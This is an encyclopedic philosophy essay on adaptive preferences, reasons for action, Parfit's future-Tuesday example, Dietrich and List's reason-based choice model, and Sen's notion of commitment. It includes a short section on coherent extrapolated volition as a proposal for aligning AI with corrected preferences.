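Some preferences seem defective even though the person has made no factual mistake. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in 1982 to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if people give up wanting what they can't have. An adaptive preference, in this sense, is one shaped by a person's limited options.

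Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. People who have been poor all their lives may learn to want little and take pleasure in small comforts, so a measure based on satisfied desires makes their deprivation look smaller than it is. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty of the widows did, though there is little reason to think that the widows were healthier.

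A doctor could have corrected the widows' beliefs about their health, but information would have helped less in a case Martha Nussbaum describes. Vasanti, an Indian woman, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She knew the beatings were painful and bad, but she thought of them as part of a woman's lot. She lacked the idea that she had a right to be treated differently, which is not the kind of fact Brandt's value-free procedure could supply. Sen and Nussbaum therefore assess people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about safely, rather than by whether they are content.

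Defenders of preference theories reply that many people in such cases haven't adapted their preferences. The philosopher Harriet Baber argued in 2007 that a woman who stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be destitute is making the best of bad options. She would much prefer a safe home and an income, so a preference theory already implies that she is badly off. This reply is convincing for women who would leave if they could, but it doesn't apply to someone who has stopped wanting anything better.

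Adaptation isn't always bad, either. A runner whose knee gives out may come to love swimming, and her pleasure in it doesn't seem defective. Elster tried to separate good adaptation from bad by how the preference arose. The fox changes its mind without noticing why, whereas a person can deliberately train herself to want what she can have. But the runner may never have decided to love swimming, so this distinction doesn't explain why her new preference seems fine.

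In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader focuses on how preferences affect a person's life. She is concerned with those that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions hostile to it, and that they would probably give up in better conditions. She stresses that people with such preferences can still think for themselves, and wants aid workers to discuss changes with them instead of deciding for them. Her account deals well with both the runner and Vasanti, but only because it includes a view of what flourishing is, so a preference theorist who adopts it also accepts part of an objective list.

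### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aligning AI with corrected preferences. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, a very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that people would share. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that extrapolated Fred's volition would give him box B.

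Yudkowsky expected most cases to be harder than this, and described three warning signs. "Spread" is uncertainty about what the person would want, "muddle" is conflict among the person's extrapolated wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He proposed that the AI act only where the extrapolated wishes are clear and agree, and that it should take less agreement to stop the AI than to make it act.

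These precautions partly answer Sobel and Rosati. If a person's extrapolated selves disagree about two lives, the AI can treat this as spread and leave the choice alone. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* also notes that the proposal, as he understands it, consults people's extrapolated selves about which ethical theory to use and doesn't define a good life by their judgement. Enoch's objection therefore has less force here, because someone who thinks that better-informed people are merely more likely to be right about what is good has a clear reason to correct for ignorance.

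Velleman's objection applies to AI more directly. An AI would have to extrapolate people's wishes in some order and present the facts in some way, and Ron's case shows that the presentation alone can reverse a preference. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to use the extrapolation method people would wish it to use, but the AI needs a starting method to find out what that is, and its designers have to choose it. If they can't tell which of several reasonable methods is right, the AI could run them all and act only where the results agree. That would be safer, but the results might agree too rarely for the AI to do much.

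Adaptive preferences would be harder to detect, because they needn't show up as disagreement. If nearly everyone has learned to expect little, their extrapolated wishes could agree closely and still be too modest. The designers might correct this by imagining people who had grown up in better conditions, but they would need to know which conditions are better. The proposal also has no separate rule to exclude malicious preferences, as Harsanyi's does. It relies on people becoming kinder, or at least disagreeing about whom to hurt, as they learn more and think longer.

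## Rationality as acting on good reasons

A person can know all the relevant facts, reason without mistakes and still want something absurd. Hume's man who would let the whole world perish to save his finger from a scratch may have consistent preferences and no false beliefs. Philosophers who put reasons first think he can still be criticised, because they judge preferences by normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action or an attitude. If a film is funny, that is a reason to watch it and to want to watch it. On this view, a preference can be a bad response to the facts, just as a belief can be a bad response to the evidence.

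Parfit compares three theories of what a person has most reason to do. On the Instrumental Theory, it is whatever would best fulfil her present desires. On the Deliberative Theory, it is whatever would best fulfil the desires she would have after ideal deliberation, a standard close to Harsanyi's true preferences. The Critical Present-aim Theory adds that some desires are irrational in themselves, and that reason may require others, such as a concern for people in need. Otherwise, what she has most reason to do still depends on her desires.

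Suppose Hume's man has a Doomsday Machine and, after ideal deliberation, still wants to use it to spare his finger. The Deliberative Theory implies that switching it on would be rational. Its defenders could reply that nobody thinking clearly would want this. But if they make that true by definition, they have already decided which desires are irrational. If they mean it as a prediction, it may be false. Parfit thinks a complete theory should explain what is wrong with such a desire even if nobody has it.

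### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (Parfit, 1995), the man would choose great agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his own and will hurt as much as on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he will mind it as anyone would.

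His preferences when he makes the choice are perfectly consistent. We could give a painless week a utility of 0, agony on Tuesday also 0, a mild pain on Wednesday −1 and agony on Wednesday −100. He can maximise expected utility with these numbers as well as anyone else can with theirs. To conclude that he is irrational, Parfit needs three premises that the axioms don't supply:

- The awfulness of a future pain gives the person who will suffer it a reason to avoid it, whether or not he cares about it now.
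- The fact that the pain will be on a Tuesday does nothing to weaken that reason.
- Someone who knows all this and still prefers the agony is open to rational criticism, and isn't merely unusual.

One might try to support the premise about Tuesdays with a general principle that the timing of a pain never matters, since a pain doesn't hurt any less for being later. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, calls this an excellent argument but warns that it would also count against anyone who cares more about his own pain than about a stranger's, since a pain doesn't hurt any less for being someone else's.

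Most people also care about when a pain occurs. In another of Parfit's examples, a patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of the last few hours, because the staff give everyone a drug to make them forget a very painful operation. The nurse has mixed up two patients' records. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today. He hopes it was the ten hours, as most people would, though this means far more pain in his life as a whole. If that hope is reasonable, there is no general rule against caring about when a pain occurs. Parfit later said he doubted that anyone could justify this bias towards the future, so he could keep the general rule, but he would have to criticise an attitude that nearly everyone has.

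The example therefore seems to depend on a direct judgement that Tuesdays are irrelevant. Adams (1989) similarly points out that Parfit demands arguments from people who give special importance to their own interests, but offers none for treating pain as rationally important and the smell of eucalyptus as unimportant. Parfit just finds this obvious. Few claims about reasons are more secure than that agony is worth avoiding, but Parfit can't derive this claim from premises that a determined Humean already accepts.

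Parfit uses such an odd example because he thinks it resembles a common attitude. People often put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. In his view, they too treat a mere date as a reason, although a distant date seems less arbitrary than a Tuesday.

### The man who turns on radios

The man in Parfit's example lacks a concern that he apparently ought to have, while Warren Quinn's 1993 example is a man with a drive that no reason seems to support. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on. He doesn't want music or news, or even to hear a noise. He doesn't act mechanically, since he will stay out of a room if he believes its radios are wired to explosives. But his state is only this disposition to act.

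Quinn thinks the disposition may explain why the man turns on a radio, but gives him no reason at all to do so, even when it would cost him nothing. The example is aimed at anyone who accepts both of the following claims:

- A desire is just a state that, together with a person's beliefs, disposes him to act.
- Every desire gives a person at least some reason to do what would satisfy it.

Together these claims imply that the radio man has a reason to turn on radios. If Quinn is right that he has none, at least one of the claims is false. The case doesn't show which, and philosophers disagree about what the man is missing.

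Quinn thinks the man lacks the thought that turning on radios leads to something good. T. M. Scanlon agrees, and finds the urge bizarre because the man sees nothing good about a radio being on. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, think he instead lacks a feeling, since the prospect of turning on a radio doesn't attract him. They conclude that he has no desire to do it, because they take desires to be dispositions to feel attraction or aversion.

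Smithies and Weiss's argument depends on the claim that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for him to believe, on reflection, that he has one. They use "reason" for what makes an action rational given the person's limited information, not for what a fully informed adviser would recommend. If the radio man asked himself why he was turning on radios, he would find nothing to be said for it. He would even have to watch his own behaviour to learn that he was disposed to do it. Someone who felt drawn to turning on radios would notice that feeling when he reflected, and it would seem to him to count in favour of turning them on.

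The two diagnoses differ over attractions to worthless things. Donald Davidson imagined a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. Jonathan Dancy thinks that wanting to do something silly can't make it any more sensible, so the yen gives the man no reason. Smithies and Weiss reply that he has a reason to drink the paint but a much stronger reason not to, because it will make him sick. They think people say he has no reason because he has none worth acting on.

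Harmless whims give their view some support. A child who feels like stepping only on the dark paving stones seems to have some reason to do it, even if she doesn't believe there is anything good about dark paving stones. Quinn could answer that the game is fun and that fun is good. That answer is less convincing if she is drawn to the dark stones but doesn't enjoy stepping on them.

### Facts, attitudes and scrutiny

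In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon doesn't try to define a reason beyond calling it a consideration that counts in favour of something. He thinks most desires involve seeing something as a reason. Wanting a drink, in the ordinary sense, is partly to keep noticing how pleasant it would be and to take this as a reason to have one. Joseph Raz, in *Engaging Reason* (1999), similarly takes reasons to be facts that show what is good about an action. He thinks such facts usually leave people with several worthwhile options, some of them incommensurable, and that people may then simply choose. On this view, preferences matter mostly in choosing between things that are each worth having.

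This reverses the usual order of explanation. Nadia thought it best to visit her aunt because her aunt had seen nobody all week. A pill that removed Nadia's preference for visiting would leave her aunt just as lonely, so taking it would be a strange way to deal with the problem. But if the point of visiting were to satisfy Nadia's preference, the pill would remove that point too.

Reasons-first theorists can still allow that people's reasons vary with their tastes. Parfit thinks his reason for reading a book is usually something about the book, such as its wit. But if a book explains the causes of the First World War, he has a reason to read it for that only if he wants to know what they were. Even an irrational desire can matter indirectly. Someone with claustrophobia who knows that a small room is safe can still have a good reason to leave, because he intensely dislikes being in it.

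Elizabeth Anderson bases her account on attitudes instead. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways. For example, they love a sister, respect a rival, admire a painting and merely use a kettle. An action is rational if it adequately expresses the attitudes that it makes sense to have towards the people and things involved. Suppose Nadia paid a stranger £20 to sit with her aunt for an hour. Her aunt would have as much company as if Nadia had gone herself, but Nadia would have expressed less love. On Anderson's view, Nadia can't decide what to do just by ranking outcomes, because the value of bringing about an outcome depends on how it makes sense for her to care about her aunt.

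A decision theorist could treat "company from a niece" and "company from a paid stranger" as different outcomes, but he would need to know about love to do so, just as he had to know about manners to excuse the guest who left the last apple. Anderson could accept his utility function and say that the attitude of love explains it.

Sen's proposal in *Rationality and Freedom* (2002) is less specific about what people should value. He thinks rationality requires people to subject their aims and values, as well as their choices, to reasoned scrutiny. He imagines a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife. If rationality were only about means, the obvious advice would be to get a sharper knife. Sen thinks the man should also ask whether he has any reason to cut off his toes.

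Sen's test improves on advice about knives, but it has the problem Parfit found in the Deliberative Theory. The man might think hard about his toes and carry on. If any aim that survives honest reflection passes the test, his does too. If his carrying on proves that he didn't reflect properly, the test relies on a view about which aims are worth having. Sen might accept this, since reasoned scrutiny presumably means looking for reasons and not just thinking for a long time.

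### Humean replies

Few modern Humeans hold that every desire gives a person a reason. In *Desires, Whims and Values*, Donald Hubin describes neo-Humeanism as the view that what it is rationally advisable for an agent to do depends ultimately on the agent's own contingent "conative states", such as desires. He rejects the crude version, that all and only a person's actual desires give reasons, partly because desires can rest on false beliefs. A Humean can also refuse to count urges that conflict with what a person values, which would probably exclude the radio man's urge.

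Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for a view of this kind in *Internal and External Reasons* (1980). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motivations he already has. These include loyalties, projects and moral commitments as well as cravings, and sound deliberation can correct mistakes and draw on the imagination. Williams argued that a reason must be something a person could act on. If no sound reasoning could lead him from his present motivations to the action, then saying that he has a reason to do it can't explain how he would ever do it for that reason. In a later paper, Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call this man selfish or brutal, or say that things would be better if he were kinder. But if he really has no concern that kindness would serve, Williams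 thought we could not truthfully add that he has a reason to be kinder.

Parfit denies that beliefs about reasons have to motivate anyone. He borrows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's example of a woman so depressed that she doesn't care about anything. She can still believe that she has a reason to act, because she will regret it later if she doesn't. This shows that a reason can leave someone unmoved, but Williams could accept that, since depression may stop people from acting on concerns they would otherwise have. The man who is cruel to his wife is a harder case because he never cared about her, so there is no concern for anything to block. Parfit would say that her suffering gives him a reason anyway, and here he and Williams seem to disagree about what a reason is.

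In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder holds that whenever a fact is a reason for someone to act, one of that person's desires explains why. He imagines that there will be dancing at a party. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley doesn't, so Ronnie has a reason to go that Bradley lacks. The reason is a fact about the party, and Ronnie's love of dancing explains why this fact is a reason for him. Schroeder can therefore agree with Scanlon that people who are deciding what to do mostly think about the world and not about their own desires.

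Critics object that this view implies absurd reasons, such as a reason to turn on every radio. Schroeder answers that people are poor judges of whether someone has no reason at all to do something, because they ignore reasons too weak to mention. He also denies that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it, so a man with a powerful urge to turn on radios could have only a negligible reason to do so. This makes the example less of a problem, but a Humean then needs something other than strength of desire to explain why some reasons are weightier than others.

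Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks that a person's reasons for action depend on their own values and what follows from them, so an eccentric whose values are fully coherent need not be making any mistake. She argues that such people seem irrational largely because philosophers describe them in so little detail.

Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her two ways of filling in the example. In one, the man starts to care about the agony when Tuesday arrives. His earlier self schedules it and his Tuesday self tries to cancel it, so they are almost like two people in conflict. This raises the separate question of whether he may impose agony on his Tuesday self.

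In the other, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this character Indy and supposes that some quirk of evolution makes him feel detached from pain one day in seven, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. Indy feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so it seems sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because Indy doesn't suffer then. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions on a machine that can produce any experience. On Tuesday it would make him suffer intensely and believe that it was Wednesday, so that his usual detachment wouldn't help. On Wednesday it would make him suffer only moderately. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original character.

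The objection convincingly defends Parfit's example, because Street made the man seem reasonable by changing what his Tuesdays feel like, and the new choice reverses that change. It doesn't refute her broader view. She could accept that choosing Tuesday looks crazy and say that this is how it looks to people who care about their own suffering every day of the week.

Parfit has a more general argument against her position. He says that anyone who thinks there can't be reasons for caring about things should also conclude that there can't be reasons for believing them, and "might as well give up both philosophy and science". Humeans usually answer that beliefs are meant to fit the facts, so evidence can count for or against them, but desires have no such standard to meet. Parfit would say they do, because some things are worth wanting and others aren't.

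### Petrol in the glass

Williams also described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the glass in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams thought the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although the man believes that he does. But nobody would call him irrational if he drank it. Smithies and Weiss say that drinking it is rational but not advisable.

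John Broome argued in 2007 that being rational can't simply be a matter of responding correctly to one's reasons. Suppose two people have the same desires, beliefs and evidence. One has gin in his glass and the other has petrol, and both drink. They are equally rational, because there is no difference between their minds. But the petrol was a strong reason for one of them not to drink, so rationality must depend on something other than their reasons. Broome thinks it consists in meeting requirements on how a person's attitudes fit together. For example, someone who believes he ought to do something must intend to do it, and someone who intends an end must intend what he believes to be the necessary means.

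Smithies and Weiss instead define a second kind of reason that depends only on the person's own perspective. On their view, the man's evidence that the glass contains gin gives him a reason to drink, and being rational means responding to reasons of this kind.

Niko Kolodny asked in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) whether people have any reason to meet requirements like Broome's. Suppose the man is sure that he ought to drink what is in his glass but puts it down out of weakness of will. His irrationality has saved his life. Being rational usually serves people well, and perhaps that is why they should be rational, but here it would have killed him. Kolodny concluded that there is no general reason to be rational as such. He argued that the requirements seem to have authority because someone who is told that he is being irrational takes this to mean that, as he sees things, he has reason to act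 differently.

This distinction removes part of the disagreement about future Tuesdays. Suppose the indifferent man sincerely judges that agony on a Tuesday gives him no reason to avoid it, and plans accordingly. His attitudes are coherent, so he may be rational in Broome's sense. Scanlon also reserves "irrational" mainly for people who go against their own judgement about their reasons, as Nadia did on her sofa. Parfit applies the word more broadly, to anything "open to rational criticism". They could agree that the man is coherent and still disagree with Street about whether he is overlooking a reason.

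### A model that derives preferences from reasons

Standard decision theory takes a person's preferences between fully described outcomes as given. New information can change which gamble she prefers, but not how she ranks the outcomes. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive that ranking from her reasons and so allow it to change. Their model is about motivating reasons, the considerations that affect what someone prefers, whether or not they should. Each reason is a proposition true of some options and false of others, such as "this car is fast".

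Let M be the set of reasons that motivate a person at a given time. Dietrich and List assume two axioms:

- If exactly the same reasons in M are true of two options, she is indifferent between them.
- If further reasons start to motivate her, but none of them is true of either option, her preference between the two stays the same.

Given a mild assumption about which sets of reasons can motivate her, they prove that her preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if a single "weighing relation" lies behind them. This relation compares combinations of reasons. If M(x) stands for the reasons in M that are true of x, then

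x ≽ y exactly when the weighing relation ranks M(x) at least as high as M(y).

In the simplest case, each reason has a numerical weight and the person adds up the weights. In Dietrich and List's example, Carla has to vote for one of two health care plans. The Private plan would make care cheap for her but wouldn't be available to everyone. The Public plan would be available to everyone but wouldn't be cheap for her. She gives "available to everyone" a weight of 2 and "cheap for me" a weight of 1.

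| What motivates her | Private | Public | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "cheap for me" | 1 | 0 | Private |
| Only "available to everyone" | 0 | 2 | Public |
| Both | 1 | 2 | Public |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

At first Carla thinks only about her own bills and prefers the Private plan. Then a neighbour who can't get insurance tells her what it is like, and whether everyone can get care starts to matter to her too. Now she prefers the Public plan. She may have known all along which plan covered whom, and the weights she gives to reasons are the same as before, but the set of reasons that matter to her has changed.

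Dietrich and List extend the model to uncertain outcomes by treating the weight of a combination of reasons as its utility. Suppose the Public plan might fail in parliament, leaving Carla with care that is neither cheap nor available to everyone. If both reasons motivate her and the plan passes with probability p, its expected utility is 2p, compared with 1 for a Private plan that is certain to pass. She should vote for the Public plan if p is above one half. Standard expected utility theory is the special case in which M never changes and includes enough reasons to allow any assignment of utilities to outcomes.

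The model can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a buyer can choose between a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. He ranks speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. When he compares two cars, he considers only how they differ, so he chooses the Beetle over the hybrid for its speed, the hybrid over the Hummer for its environmental friendliness, and the Hummer over the Beetle for its size. If some cars had only one of these features and others had none, and he weighed all three reasons together, his preferences could satisfy the axioms only if his weighing relation was transitive.

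Like Broome's traveller Maurice, this buyer might be confused or sensible, and we can't tell which from the model alone. The model does help identify questions to ask him, such as why he ignores a feature that both cars share, or why he weighs the features as he does.

The second axiom has an apparent counterexample. A man prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant. Then he starts to care about having Bordeaux with dinner, which makes him more sophisticated about food in general, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so under the axiom his preference shouldn't have changed. Dietrich and List answer that a second reason, the sophistication of the food, must have started to motivate him at the same time. That is plausible here, but if they can always add another reason after the fact, the axiom will never rule anything out. They need independent evidence of what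 motivates a person, such as what the person pays attention to.

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, makes a similar point. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to be in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. The model would predict your choice just as well with the colour of the cup as your only reason. To rule this out, we must already know which properties are your reasons, so the model can't explain what makes them reasons.

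Schwarz also points out that many ordinary reasons don't fit the model. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but it will rain whether or not you carry one. Carrying the umbrella is better because it keeps you dry. The model covers the things that ultimately matter to a person, but not the facts that show her how to get them. The petrol in the glass is one of these facts, because it matters to the drinker only through what it would do to him.

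Dietrich and List suggest that the same mathematics can describe normative reasons. If N is the set of reasons that ought to count, then N and the right weighing relation determine the preferences someone ought to have. This precisely distinguishes explaining a preference from justifying it. A politician may support invading an oil-producing country because it would make oil cheap. That reason explains his preference, but hardly anyone thinks it could justify a war. Another politician might care about the right things but give them the wrong weights. A third might support a good policy for bad reasons, then defend it in public with good reasons that did not motivate him.

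The model doesn't determine what belongs in N, so Parfit and Street could both use it. Parfit would include in everyone's set the awfulness of pain, whatever day of the week it occurs, while Street would first ask what the person values.

Dietrich and List's account may be more useful in everyday disagreements. Suppose Carla and her brother still want different health plans after sharing all their information. Under standard theory, they differ in taste and can only vote or compromise. On Dietrich and List's account, they can first find out whether her brother gives a plan's availability to everyone less weight than Carla does, or doesn't count it as a reason at all. If he doesn't count it, they can argue about whether he should. Dietrich and List leave open how far such arguments can also change the weight people give to their reasons.

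## Acting on a commitment against one's own preferences

Carla's preference between the health plans changed when her neighbour gave her a new reason. People also seem to act on reasons that don't change their preferences, as when someone keeps a promise she would much rather break. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argued that economists' picture of human beings leaves out this kind of action.

Sen traced the picture of people as purely self-interested to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Edgeworth didn't believe this of real people, but thought it close enough for war and trade. Revealed preference theory later made the assumption almost impossible to refute. In what Sen called this "enchanted world of definitions", anyone who chooses consistently counts as maximising her own utility, even an altruist or a class-conscious militant.

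### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about something other than yourself, sympathy and commitment. You feel sympathy when another person's welfare affects your own, as when knowing that people are being tortured makes you sick. If that knowledge doesn't make you any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment.

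Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely lets the second choose, and is angry when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," the first answers, and that is the one he got. If he would have taken it out of sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure pleased him, he would have no reason to be angry. His anger suggests that he would have been following a rule of good manners while wanting the large apple.

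Suppose Nadia had visited her aunt after all. If she went only because the thought of her aunt alone was spoiling her evening, she acted on sympathy, which Sen considered egoistic in an important sense. If she went because she had promised to, and would have gone even if it made her evening worse, she acted on a commitment.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, shows that the difference lies in Nadia's reason, not in how the evening affects her. Sen first defined commitment as choosing an option that the person believes will leave them worse off than another available option. He then widened the definition to include people who expect their choice to be best for themselves but would have made it even if it weren't. Nadia can therefore enjoy the evening with her aunt and still be acting on a commitment.

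The narrower definition also covers some cases that are not commitment. Suppose Nadia visits her aunt only to cheer herself up, though she knows the birthday dinner would cheer her up more. She has chosen less than the best for herself, as the definition requires, but her motive is still her own welfare. Peacock excludes this case by requiring a committed person to have a reason that would move her whatever she expected to gain.

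Sen called commitment "counter-preferential" because it breaks the link between what a person chooses and what is best for her. How much of standard theory this threatens depends on which assumption about self-interest it contradicts. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, sets out three that Sen separated in his later work:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
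- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own expected welfare.
- Self-goal choice: she acts only to achieve her own goals, whatever they are.

Sympathy contradicts only the assumption of self-centred welfare, which economists can easily drop. Commitment also contradicts the assumption of a self-welfare goal. Sen's most radical claim is that commitment can contradict self-goal choice too, meaning that a committed person sometimes isn't pursuing her own goals at all.

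### Why altruism may not be enough

One might think that economists could deal with all this by adding concern for others to people's preferences. The prisoner's dilemma shows when that works. Tom and Ben have committed a burglary together and promised each other to keep quiet. The police question them separately, and each can stay silent or confess. Their prison terms, in years, are:

| | Ben stays silent | Ben confesses |
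|---|---|---|
| Tom stays silent | Tom 1, Ben 1 | Tom 8, Ben 0 |
| Tom confesses | Tom 0, Ben 8 | Tom 5, Ben 5 |

If Tom cares only about his own sentence, he should confess no matter what Ben does, because 0 years is better than 1 and 5 is better than 8. The same is true of Ben. So they both confess and serve 5 years each, when they could have served 1.

Altruism solves the problem here. If Tom minds Ben's years in prison as much as his own, he wants to minimize their combined sentence. If Ben stays silent, the total is 2 years if Tom also stays silent and 8 if he confesses. If Ben confesses, the total is 8 years if Tom stays silent and 10 if he confesses too. Tom therefore stays silent either way, and so does Ben if he feels the same.

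It may not solve the problem for a large group. Imagine 10,000 households around a polluted lake. Each filter costs £50 and makes the water slightly cleaner, which is worth 1p to every household. If everyone fits one, each household pays £50 for a benefit of £100. But a household gains only 1p from its own filter, so if all the households are selfish, nobody fits one.

Suppose that each person is moderately altruistic and values a pound for a neighbour as much as 10p for herself. Her filter benefits the others by almost £100 in total, which she values at about £10, so she still won't pay £50 for it. Yet she and all her neighbours would rather everyone had a filter than nobody did, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma despite caring about each other. They would escape it if they valued one another's gains at a little over half their own. But if a penny's worth of cleaner water is too little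 for anyone to notice, even a perfect altruist might decide that her filter helps nobody and give the £50 to someone who needs it.

Anderson's comment on Sen's work discusses voting as an example of acting on a commitment against one's own preferences. Suppose a better council would be worth £100 to each of a town's 100,000 residents, or £10 million in all, and that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Voting is worth a thousandth of a penny to a selfish resident and £1 to an altruist who cares about everyone equally. The altruist could probably do more good by spending the time at a food bank.

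These numbers are for a safe election. In a close one, a vote might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, which would make it worth £1,000 to the altruist, so altruism can explain why some people vote. But people also vote where they know the result in advance, and they don't seem to be making a mistake about probabilities. Many would say they were doing their part.

### What should we do?

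Anderson takes this answer seriously. She thinks that Sen identified committed action without providing a theory of rationality on which it makes sense, and she tries to supply one. Applied to Tom and Ben, her argument runs as follows:

1. Tom and Ben may think of themselves as two individuals, each asking "What should I do?", or as members of a group, asking "What should we do?"
2. If they ask what they should do as a group, they can accept only reasons that both of them could share, because the answer has to guide them both.
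3. "Each of us should satisfy his own preferences as far as possible" fails this test. It directs Tom to try to go free at Ben's expense, and Ben to try to go free at Tom's. If both follow it, they get five years each.
4. "We should both stay silent" passes, since both can accept it as a plan for the two of them.
5. So if Tom thinks of himself as a member of the group, it is rational for him to do his part by staying silent. He doesn't need to show that his own act, taken separately, has the best consequences for him.

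The same reasoning applies to the lake and the election. A resident who asks "What should we do about the water?" isn't asking what a single filter would do.

Anderson concludes that which principle of choice is rational for a person depends on who she takes herself to be, so the question of identity comes first. Someone who regards herself as an isolated individual should maximise her own expected utility, while someone who identifies with a group should act on principles that its members could rationally adopt together. Economists normally work in the opposite order, starting with a principle of rational choice and then asking whether it is ever rational to join in with others.

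The argument works best when both men identify with the group and know that they both do. If Tom suspects that Ben is thinking only of himself, the two may not form a "we" that can reason together, and staying silent could put Tom in prison for eight years. So trust matters even though Tom isn't calculating his own advantage. Step 3 counts only against each member maximising the satisfaction of his own preferences. Tom and Ben could still maximise jointly, for example by agreeing to minimise their total time in prison.

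Anderson accepts that committed action can be rational without being moral. Tom and Ben are conspirators, and their loyalty to each other does nothing for the people they robbed. Members of a cartel likewise need joint reasoning to keep prices high, since each firm could gain by undercutting the others, and their customers pay more as a result. Anderson answers that people can come to identify with wider groups that include those the narrower group was harming and, at the limit, with humanity as a whole. According to Pauer-Studer (2006), in *Identity, Commitment, and Morality*, Anderson concedes that she can't show this last step to be rationally necessary. She argues from experience that some problems can be solved only through worldwide cooperation.

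Commitment can also harm the person who has it. If a wife always asks what would be best for the family while her husband asks what would be best for him, she will do most of the work. Pauer-Studer reports that Anderson thinks women in such roles would often do better to see themselves as rational egoists. But Anderson doesn't think egoism is enough, partly because many of these women are in no position to bargain. She wants them to see themselves as members of several groups, with the authority to decide how much each group can ask of them.

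Pauer-Studer objects that whether a principle is valid doesn't depend on the identity a person adopts. A tourist who spends one night by the lake needn't identify with the residents to have a reason not to pour paint into it. The objection seems right about moral principles, but it does less damage to the claim about Tom, whose reason to stay silent does seem to come from his partnership with Ben. Anderson can keep that claim. But the victims of cartels and burglaries mattered before anyone identified with them, so her appeal to wider groups then looks like a roundabout way of saying that they matter.

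### Commitments inside a person's ranking

Hausman thinks there is no need for a second principle of rational choice, because a person's total ranking already takes her promises into account. Suppose Tom regards breaking his word to Ben as being as bad as four more years in prison. The options he is comparing then look like this:

| | If Ben stays silent | If Ben confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tom stays silent | 1 | 8 |
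| Tom confesses | 0 + 4 = 4 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

Silence now ranks higher for Tom whatever Ben does. Tom is acting on his preferences, which the table of prison sentences never fully described. Likewise, a voter can go to the polls in a safe seat because she prefers doing her part to spending an hour at home.

If Hausman is right, Tom acts against his own interest but not against his total ranking, and Sen has to give up the word "counter-preferential". Sen would keep the point he most wanted to make, that a person's choices can't be assumed to show what is good for her. Hausman agrees with that point, so to that extent their dispute is about how to use a word.

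Hausman's usage also has drawbacks, which he accepts. The four extra years measure how much Tom's promise matters to him, not how much breaking it would harm him. An economist who inferred Tom's welfare from this ranking would conclude that he was better off serving a year in prison than going free. So anyone who includes commitments in preferences can't also define well-being as preference satisfaction. Nor can they predict what Tom will do from the prison sentences alone, because they also need to know what Tom believes he owes Ben.

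Anderson would probably say that the figure of four years records Tom's commitment without explaining it. Someone who wonders whether Tom ought to stay silent learns nothing from being told that he ranks silence first. But Hausman could accept her argument as an account of how Tom formed his ranking. He could add that most people would break a promise if enough depended on it, which is easier to understand if the promise is one consideration among others. If Anderson agreed, she would have to give up the idea that group reasoning replaces maximising preferences, and treat it instead as one of the ways people form preferences. Sen preferred to keep a person's different rankings separate, so that the person could also rank the rankings.

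### Whose goals does a committed person pursue?

The philosopher Philip Pettit focuses on Sen's claim about self-goal choice. He distinguishes commitments that change a person's goals from commitments that displace them, so that the person acts on other people's goals instead of her own. He accepts the first kind. A factory owner who stops dumping waste in the lake because of her neighbours has acquired a new goal. But Pettit finds goal-displacing commitment "highly implausible", because in ordinary psychology people act to achieve something they want, in the belief that the action will achieve it. If Nadia did something that served no goal of hers, it is hard to see in what sense it was her action.

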